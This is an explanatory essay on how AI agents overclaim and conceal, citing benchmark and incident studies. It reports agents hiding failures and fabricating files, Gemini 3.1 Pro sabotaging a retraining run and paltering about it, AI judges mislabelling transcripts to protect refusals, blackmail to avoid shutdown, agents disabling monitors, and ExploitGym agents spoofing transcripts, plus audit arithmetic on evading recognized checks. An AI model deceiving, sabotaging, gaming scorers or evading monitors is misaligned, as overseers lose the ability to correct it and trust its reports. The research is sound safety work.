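The agents in OverclaimBench could have read the remaining files. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could not do what the user asked, and compared them to human subordinates who hide failures from their superiors.

Their definition uses a function $\Phi$ that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $g$ be the user's goal, $\tau$ the transcript and $R_f$ the agent's final report. Upward deception occurs when

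$$\Phi(R_f,g)>\Phi(\tau,g)$$

Since $\Phi$ can only be 0 or 1, this happens only when the task looks like a success from the report but a failure from the transcript. The definition requires no intention to deceive, so it would also cover an agent that misread an error message and sincerely believed it had succeeded. It is also all-or-nothing, so whether it covers an agent that finished nine tenths of a job and reported finishing all of it depends on the threshold for success set for $\Phi$.

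Guo and colleagues created 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and placed an ordinary obstacle in each, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They tested 11 models, most of them released in 2025, and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent disclosed the problem. Guessing counted as honest if the agent gave any hint that it had guessed.

| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
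|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | It never opened the file | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | The information was missing | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file is unreadable but a similar one is nearby | It used the other file | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no download tool | The download failed | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus) |
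| The file to download doesn't exist | The download failed | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus) |

No model was honest in every situation. Llama 3.1 almost never secretly substituted another file, but it also almost never reported a failed download. GPT-5 always reported when a file did not exist, but it concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases.

The transcripts often show that the agent had information contradicting its report. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a blood-thinning drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and then analysed it as though they had downloaded it. DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus did this in 70% of cases where the requested file did not exist.

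Guo and colleagues then told three of the models to report any problems promptly and not to guess. Concealment fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi-k2, and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The instruction helped more than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited, but even the lowest remaining rate would be unacceptable in an officer who had been explicitly ordered not to hide failures.

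Many of the original tasks required a strict answer format, such as one choice from a list. Dropping this requirement reduced concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions rarely include an option such as "I could not open the file", so some of these agents may have been following the user's instructions too literally. An organization that wants to hear about failures should include a place to report them on its forms.

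### How training can reward a false claim

Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, and that a line such as "file not found" in a tool's output is too weak a signal to override that training. Smyth and colleagues similarly suggest that training penalizes disclosure.

Suppose a grader gives a review 1 point if it looks complete, 0.6 points if it admits a gap, and nothing if the grader catches a false claim. If the grader compares a share $c$ of the reviews with their transcripts and catches every false claim it checks, a false claim earns $1-c$ points on average. It therefore pays better than an honest admission whenever

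$$1-c>0.6$$

which means whenever the grader checks fewer than 40% of transcripts. If the grader gave no points for an honest admission, a false claim would pay better at any rate of checking short of 100%. Finishing the review would also earn a full point, but on a long job the agent may rarely manage it.

These scores are invented, but OpenAI has described something similar. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

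However, a model could learn to make false claims even if training never rewarded one. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, graders would have rewarded only true reports, but the model could have learned only to say that the work was done. The problem would appear later, when a user assigned a job so tedious that the agent claimed to have done it without doing it. Checking more transcripts during training would not fix this unless the training also included tedious jobs.

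Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. OpenAI reported one attempt at a remedy, in which it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may be why GPT-5 did so well when a file didn't exist. But the GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

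### Seeking apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that AI agents aim to appear to have done the job and oversell incomplete work.

On his account, agents can do this without planning to deceive anyone. Training has left them with heuristics that make work look finished, and they use motivated reasoning to justify leaving the work unfinished. An agent that has skipped the last 50 files might reason that they are probably similar to the others, and that the user mainly wants a clear summary. Each step sounds reasonable, and together they lead the agent to conclude that it can stop.

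Greenblatt also reports that agents often admit the gap when asked about it. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, because the protective officer, who borrowed sacks before an inspection, would have had an answer ready. But a question can suggest its own answer. "Did you really read every file?" implies doubt, and a sycophantic model might confess to skipping files it had read. Researchers could test for this by asking the same question after complete and incomplete reviews and checking the confessions against the transcripts. OverclaimBench doesn't provide this comparison, because Smyth and colleagues chose not to question the agents afterwards in order to keep the task natural.

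Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own use of these systems, which he says is unusual. He often leaves agents to work unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He finds that cheating becomes more likely as a task requires more work from the agents, and that agents respond well to even a hint from a person that something still needs doing. This fits the finding that simple reviews did not reliably produce overclaiming. It also means a user who checks in every few minutes might see little of the problem.

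### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can learn to make its work look finished without any notion of who is judging it. It might also represent its grader, the process that scores its work, and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second behaviour reward-seeking.

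The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

Such clear cases are rare. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers want will behave the same way. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

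Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work reliably, because a capable model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model through further training:

1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. A language model broke the description into facts and turned these into a large collection of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.
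3. They trained a copy of the model being tested on these documents. The documents described what the grader and the leadership prefer, but not how AI models behave, so that the copy could not simply imitate an example.
4. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.
5. They gave both copies the same test about 300 times and compared the results.

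The documents give the leadership and the grader opposite preferences so that the model has to side with one of them. If it learned only that the grader rewards finishing tasks, it might infer that its developers want the same, and finish tasks out of loyalty.

Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late checkpoint of o3 a coding task that the model could complete only with a certain file-editing tool. The model also had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, in this case reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's capabilities.

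| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief therefore shifted the rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. Differences in percentages can mislead when rates are close to 0 or 100, so the researchers compared odds for other tests in the study. Comparing odds here also shows a larger effect on the late checkpoint. The odds of breaking a promise are $0.87/0.13\approx6.7$ for one late copy and $0.09/0.91\approx0.1$ for the other, a factor of about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint.

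The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at about the same rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. It may previously have come to assume that reward came from finishing the task. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

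In a second test, closer to the reporting of harm, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in reports to a regulator. Again, what the model believed about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 evaluations, the model increasingly chose the style the grader preferred over the one that users or the leadership preferred or a fictional EU law required, although this trend was weak or uncertain in some evaluations. When two of the other authorities disagreed, its choices changed comparatively little over training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

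The researchers also tested the method on models where they knew what to expect. They trained copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other evaluations, though, it failed to show that the copy trained to please users preferred users to the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role poorly.

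These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run, and the method assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it thinks the grader rewards.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the model's purpose. It changed the reward but not what the supervisor knew, the reverse of the test proposed earlier for the district officer. A model that cares only about its score should respond to a change in reward, but so should one that wants a high score to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish between the two. The late checkpoint resembles the frightened officer, who would report honestly if the ministry began promoting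 people for it, but the experiment can't rule out that the model, like the protective officer, has another aim to protect.

### Habit or pursuit of reward

In August 2026, researchers and users debated whether agents oversell their work out of habit or to pursue reward. A habit here means behaviour that stays the same whatever the agent learns during a conversation, whereas an agent pursuing reward changes its approach when it learns that its usual one won't earn approval.

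The original argument for habit began with everyday experience. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Yet a programmer who used the model almost every day could not recall it ever cheating. The model was useful for ordinary work, and it would have been nearly useless if it had treated every request as a test to game.

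The behavior that persisted in ordinary use looked mechanical. Models repeat stock phrases that presumably once pleased a grader, even after a user objects. They can explain accurately why the phrases don't work on that user and then use them again. A model seeking approval from the user, or even from an imagined judge who could see the user's annoyance, should stop. On this view, overselling is also a habit rather than an attempt to win approval.

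According to this argument, models pursue reward when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a clear goal and a score at the end, but mostly behave well when it looks like a conversation with a person.

Some people who replied disagreed, and cited the contrastive-belief experiment as direct evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. They also thought the argument gave one person's experience too much weight, because other users regularly see agents game routine coding tasks. One developer would leave an agent to work until it passed a few hundred tests, and return hours later to a message reporting success. The agent had disabled 15 of the tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program.

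Others proposed different explanations for the good behaviour. Supervision may matter more than whether a task looks graded, since the worst cases come from long runs in which nobody checks on the model. The good behaviour may also be a way of pursuing reward. If developers train a model on realistic requests and grade it by complicated criteria, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. The model would then behave the same way in daily use whether its goal was to help the user or to score well.

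The defender of the habit view accepted the contrastive-belief experiment and said the claim had always been about context. Critics replied that this claim was much weaker than the original one had seemed.

The two sides' best evidence is compatible. The stock phrases show that some behaviour does not respond to what a user says in conversation. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by retraining it. They then tested it mostly on coding tasks that resemble its training, where the habit view also predicts that it will pursue reward. Neither set of evidence covers a routine file review with no visible score.

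Guo and colleagues found that a few sentences of instruction reduced concealment by between two fifths and three fifths, which is evidence against a completely fixed habit in such settings. But this doesn't show that models work out what a grader wants, since a model could also follow instructions by habit.

A more direct test would apply the contrastive method to OverclaimBench. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents describing graders who always compare reports with transcripts, and another on documents describing graders who never do. If overclaiming is a habit, both copies should claim equally often to have done a complete review. If it is a way of pursuing reward, the copy trained on graders who always compare should read more files or admit more gaps.

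Why an agent makes false reports matters more to an organization choosing how to check them than to a user who reads just one. An agent with a fixed habit will keep making the same false claim, and the organization can keep catching it by comparing the report with the transcript. An agent that pursues reward may become honest once that comparison affects its score, but it may also learn to alter the transcript. Some OpenAI agents tried to do this in July 2026, when they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

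## What shows that AI systems sometimes conceal on purpose?

Altering a transcript is stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than overclaiming is. An agent can overclaim without any plan or pressure to lie, but it gains from altering a transcript only if somebody reads the transcript and believes it.

When an AI system's report contradicts the record, this shows, or nearly shows, that the system knew the truth, but not that it meant to mislead. A stated plan to mislead is one kind of evidence of purpose. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought, and this text sometimes states what a reader must not discover. The chain of thought may not reflect what drives the model, so a plan is stronger evidence if the model then carries it out. Researchers can also check whether false reports occur mainly when they protect a goal the model is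 pursuing, and whether they stop once they no longer protect it. To test for evasion, researchers can compare a model's behavior when it believes someone is watching with its behavior when it doesn't.

### Early tests

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and others at Apollo Research had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. The model received an inside tip, traded on it, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its written reasoning showed that it knew the manager would disapprove. The messages alone would not have shown this, because Shkolnikov's coin-flipping machine could have produced the same ones.

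Apollo tested six newer models in 2024. It gave each model a goal and let the model discover documents showing, for example, that its developers planned to replace it. Five of the six schemed in at least one scenario, for instance by disabling oversight or deliberately doing badly on a test. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes scheming as knowingly deceiving humans to pursue the model's own goals while concealing its true capabilities and intentions. In many of the scenarios, though, the prompt had supplied the goal and urged the model to pursue it above all else. The tests therefore showed that models could scheme when given a reason, but did not show that they would have a reason to scheme without being given one.

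Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a simulated workplace to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's later models did much better on that test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a follow-up in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test, although suppressing those representations could also have disrupted something else.

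### A sabotaged run reported as a success

For their new case studies, Lynch and colleagues created fictional workplaces and had an AI auditor play the people in them. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to retrain a model to remove its internal representations of introspection. In Gemini's message history, it had objected that the model would lose its ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

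Gemini noted in its reasoning that the team would restart the job if Gemini cancelled it, and continued, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, so the run finished normally but removed nothing. It considered whether to mention this, then reported that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors. Because the run had finished without errors, this was a palter (a true statement used to mislead) and not an outright lie.

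The files contained the zeros, and Gemini had written out its plan in its reasoning. When the project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved data, Gemini admitted that it had not. It later wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence by itself, but this one matches what Gemini wrote before it acted.

This meets the purpose test, because the plan would have failed if the team had known about the zeros. It is less clear whether Gemini was evasive, since it told the truth once someone asked a precise question. In another run it went further, inventing the measurements the team expected and directing a reviewer to a different copy of the model.

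Gemini interfered with the run in 19 of 20 attempts and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid a change once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though many made unauthorized changes and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. Disobedience was much more common than concealment. However, a model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still have a true concealment rate as high as 16%.

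### Labels chosen for their effect

In the second case study, the models reported on another model's behaviour. Developers often use AI judges to label transcripts and then train new models on the results. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

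According to the prompt, developers would also use transcripts with this label to train that behaviour out of future models. An honest answer would therefore help them remove a refusal that the judge might approve of.

| Judge | Wrong labels, out of 90 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
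| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would train refusals away. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, but Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7% and Opus 4.8's to 3.3%. With no stated consequence, Mythos Preview's error rate was 27.8%. Some errors therefore came from ambiguity in the question, since a judge could argue that a refusal complied with some higher rule, but most of Mythos Preview's errors depended on the label's stated consequence.

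When the researchers tightened the definition so that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, the Claude models' error rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Several of the models often declined to give a label instead. In another version, the researchers kept the original definition but added an official option to decline. The Claude judges mostly took that option, but still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts, even though they could have honestly declined.

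This is the study's best experimental evidence of purpose because it doesn't depend on interpreting the judges' reasoning. The preference for the false answer changed with the advantage gained from misleading someone, as Shkolnikov's condition requires. The experiment did not vary what the developers already knew, which would have been a further check.

The table doesn't rank the models by honesty. The transcripts showed Claude defending values that the Claude models acting as judges probably share. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled almost everything correctly, was the model that had repeatedly sabotaged the training run.

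Some models also mislabelled the results of longer jobs. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an auditor, questioned another model, wrote a report and added a label. In one case, its report accurately described a refusal, but its label was "compliant". A training system that used only the label would have treated the refusal as compliance. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs where the correct one would train refusals away. When the researchers reversed the consequence, Opus 4.6 and the two other auditors tested made no errors in 30 runs.

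### Concealment on someone else's behalf

The intent to conceal can also come from the user. In a third scenario, a founder closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to write to the investors. The company's records included a $35,000 transfer to the founder. GPT-5.5 drafted a reply to a worried investor that left out the payment, then replaced the spreadsheet line that recorded it, as the founder had asked. GPT-5.5 never stated in its reasoning that it was helping to conceal anything.

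Models altered such records in anywhere from none of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to all 20 (DeepSeek V4). It makes little difference to the investors whether the model or the founder wanted the payment hidden. But a model that follows a dishonest instruction needs a different remedy from one that misleads the person giving the instructions.

### Reasons for doubt

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and revised their scenarios until some models failed. A search like this can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. A low rate for one model may only mean that nobody found the scenario in which it would fail.

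The models may also have been role-playing. Gemini read that it was a technical lead who had worked on the project for two months and been overruled, and a character in that position might plausibly defy the decision in secret. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the scenario might be a test. It hid its changes in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion mattered. The other models almost never hid anything in the same sort of scenario, so the scenario did not make concealment inevitable, but Gemini may still have been role-playing.

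A false report misleads its reader whether or not the system was role-playing. Role-play matters more for predicting when a system will conceal information, because a model that does so only when its situation resembles a thriller is less dangerous to a ministry than one that does so when reporting grain harvests.

Collections of real cases don't rely on staged scenarios, but they have other weaknesses. Common Dreams (2026) describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, that found nearly 700 incidents of "scheming" in posts on the social media platform X. The monthly number rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, but the rise could partly reflect more people using agents or posting about them.

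Most of the incidents had low stakes, and many would count as overclaiming. In one, a coding agent that had invented data told its user it had been hurrying "so you'd stop being angry". Taken literally, this describes a frightened subordinate, but the agent gave this explanation to an angry user, so it may have been just another attempt to please.

### Incidents that nobody staged

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more selective catalogue. It lists cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scores each case separately for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task.

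By June 2026 the catalogue held 44 incidents. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

These numbers don't give a rate either. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from over 100 successful cheats. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, so companies that publish more will appear more often. Companies supplied two more anonymously. Claude Opus 4.7 decided where each incident fell on the scale within its broad severity category, often from a short description.

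Some of the documented behaviour is hard to explain as carelessness. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article on METR's findings, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". The change was useful only if a reader would otherwise have become suspicious. According to the article, METR found that agents cut corners and deceive when a task is hard and nobody is watching closely, but did not conclude that such agents have coherent long-term goals.

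An agent also deceived a real person during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in summer 2026. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI discovered the incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

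AISI had asked the agent to solve a hacking challenge, given it internet access and switched off its cyber safety filters. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and that describing it as "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. This is a good reason not to conclude that the agent rebelled, but a weaker reason to doubt that it deceived, because the false identities could work only if the maintainer believed in them, whoever had set the goal. Role-play is also a less convincing explanation. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 very hard to divert from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people.

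### Alerts that stopped

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that affected its reporting channels. On 3 October an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat application, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab* (2026) explains that the monitor kept running and storing its results but no longer notified anyone automatically. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while adapting code, then told the programmer that it had not done so.

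NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation". OpenAI was still investigating whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first case could easily be excessive obedience, since an alert is a kind of message. OpenAI could test this by giving agents the same instruction in projects where the automatic messages have nothing to do with safety. If the agents switch those messages off just as often, they probably aren't trying to avoid monitoring. The false denial in the second case is more suspicious, but the agent might have lost track of what it had removed.

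OpenAI had already halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said the model was much better at completing tasks but had behaved in unauthorized ways. This is evidence of overreach, but the Associated Press account does not mention concealment.

In September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, including some attempts to bypass monitors. Public catalogues therefore cover a small and unrepresentative share of the incidents the companies are investigating, and more evidence may emerge.

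### The Hugging Face agents

The largest documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an ordinary test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a code called a flag. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

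Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts or deceive the scorer. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents' reasoning, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and for around 60 it was the main motive.

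At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, agents made the record show false output for some of their commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST", and the agent celebrated the success in its reasoning. All the cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

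These agents pass all three tests. Many knew that their tasks were impossible, wanted the scorer to believe otherwise, and worked to defeat the check that would have exposed them. They had not been given a story about wronged colleagues or an approaching shutdown.

When the agents reasoned about transcripts, they always had the automated scorer in mind. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, such as an agent that labelled malicious code sent to Hugging Face as temporary diagnostics. The agents almost never thought of telling anyone about the attack. METR found between three and six that considered it, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. So most of the agents' silence didn't require a plan to deceive humans.

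METR relied heavily on AI assistants to establish all this. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. One of METR's assistants summarized the incident with the false diagnostics label without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the omission was intentional, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

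### When the inspector decides the reward

The frightened officer had no reason to fool an inspector, because his post didn't depend on anyone believing his figure. But if the ministry paid him only after an inspector confirmed the figure, he would have the same reason to borrow sacks as the protective officer, even without a secret plan for the district or a wish to keep the ministry ignorant for its own sake.

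Suppose the earlier grader, who gave 1 point for a complete review and 0.6 for admitting a gap, checks every transcript. If the agent can alter the transcript convincingly with probability $t$, a false claim earns $t$ points on average, and it pays better than honesty whenever

$$t>0.6$$

When a task is impossible and only the flag earns points, an agent that admits failure gets nothing. Even a small chance of fooling the scorer is therefore worth taking, unless failed tampering carries a further penalty.

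An incentive can therefore turn an agent into an adversarial mediator. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning supports this explanation, but a desire for points doesn't account for everything they did. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for others, and wrote about helping their "peers". An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

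OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated on the first evening. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat an inspection they wrongly expected.

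## Which outside checks catch distortion but miss concealment?

The Hugging Face agents aimed to fool an inspector, but a mediator can also escape detection by behaving well whenever an inspection seems to be under way. A ministry can check its officers without relying on their honesty by auditing a random sample of reports, asking someone else the same question, measuring the harm directly, or comparing a report with the record behind it. Whether these checks catch deliberate concealment depends largely on whether the mediator can tell when a check is happening.

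### What ten random checks can find

Suppose the minister's secretary drops 20% of the harmful items in the letters he summarizes. An auditor picks ten harmful items at random and looks for each one in the summaries. The chance that all ten are there is $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$, so the auditor finds at least one omission with probability 0.89.

Now suppose the secretary recognises 90% of the checks in advance and passes those items on. A check exposes him only if he fails to recognise it and also drops the item, which has a probability of $0.1\times0.2=0.02$. Ten checks now catch him with probability 0.18. In general, if he drops a share $d$ of harmful items and recognises a share $r$ of checks, then $n$ checks catch him at least once with probability

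$$1-\bigl(1-d(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

| Secretary | Chance that one check exposes him | Chance that ten checks expose him | Checks needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 20%, recognises no checks | 20% | 89% | 10 |
| Drops 20%, recognises half of them | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| Drops 20%, recognises 90% | 2% | 18% | 111 |
| Drops 20%, recognises 99% | 0.2% | 2% | 1,115 |
| Hides one grave item among 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 893 |

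The secretary in the last row reports 999 items honestly and hides the one that matters, and he doesn't need to recognise anything to do this. Ten checks miss the hidden item 99% of the time. To have the original chance of finding it, the auditor would need to check almost every item.

These figures assume that the auditor draws independently from all the harmful items and always notices an omission. Finding harmful items to check may also be difficult. If only one letter in ten reports harm and the auditor draws from all the letters, each check again has a 2% chance of exposing the secretary, even if he recognises none of the checks.

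If an auditor saves time by taking all ten items from one district, the checks are no longer independent. Suppose the secretary drops everything from one district in five and reports the rest faithfully. This auditor will catch him only 20% of the time, no matter how many items the auditor checks there.

The formula also assumes that the secretary recognises each check independently of the others. But if all the checks share some feature, such as the auditor's handwriting, he will recognise either all of them or none, depending on whether he has learned to spot it. If there is a 90% chance that he has, ten checks catch him about 9% of the time, and adding more of the same kind can't raise this above 10%.

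### Automatic pollution monitors

China's central government used to rely on local environmental bureaus for air pollution figures. The bureaus collected the readings and sent them in without outside validation, so they could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include cleaner air.

From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact date of automation. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35%, or about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, and stayed higher.

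The air had apparently not got worse. In the working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) report that neither satellite measurements nor readings from US consulates in five cities jumped on the same dates. The equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed. Some cities chose when to automate and might have picked a season when the air was improving, to hide their earlier underreporting. The rise was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that automated exactly on the government's deadline.

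PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less to officials' evaluations, rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. We would expect this pattern if bureaus had mostly altered their PM10 figures, but it doesn't show whether they wanted Beijing to believe those figures.

Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically significant rise, so the evidence doesn't show that every city cheated. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average rise across individual cities as 28.2 micrograms.

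Residents had also been missing this information. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, though the government was publicizing air pollution more at the same time, so better figures may not explain the whole increase.

Automated monitoring didn't end the cheating. Court documents described in Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) show that four government employees in Xi'an tampered with monitors 28 times in February and early March 2016, and that staff had stuffed the samplers with cotton. In one district, the head of monitoring first carried two sampling devices to a spot the security cameras didn't cover.

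These officials had moved from altering reports to altering the measurement, to evade a check they knew about. The ministry caught them because it had other monitors nearby. At 1 p.m. on 24 February, one station recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, while others in the same district recorded more than four times as much. An official who put cotton in every sampler in the district, and used only enough to lower the readings slightly, might have escaped detection. Only detected cases reach a court, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed.

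### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers couldn't design one that both met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. In a plea agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that employees had instead written software to recognise the official emissions test. Volkswagen was the mediator, regulators were the principal, and the test result was the report.

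Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. When the car's software detected that sequence, the car controlled its emissions well enough to pass, but on the road it controlled them much less. The software also used cues such as air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In November 2006 some employees explained the software to a supervisor, who approved it and in effect told them not to get caught.

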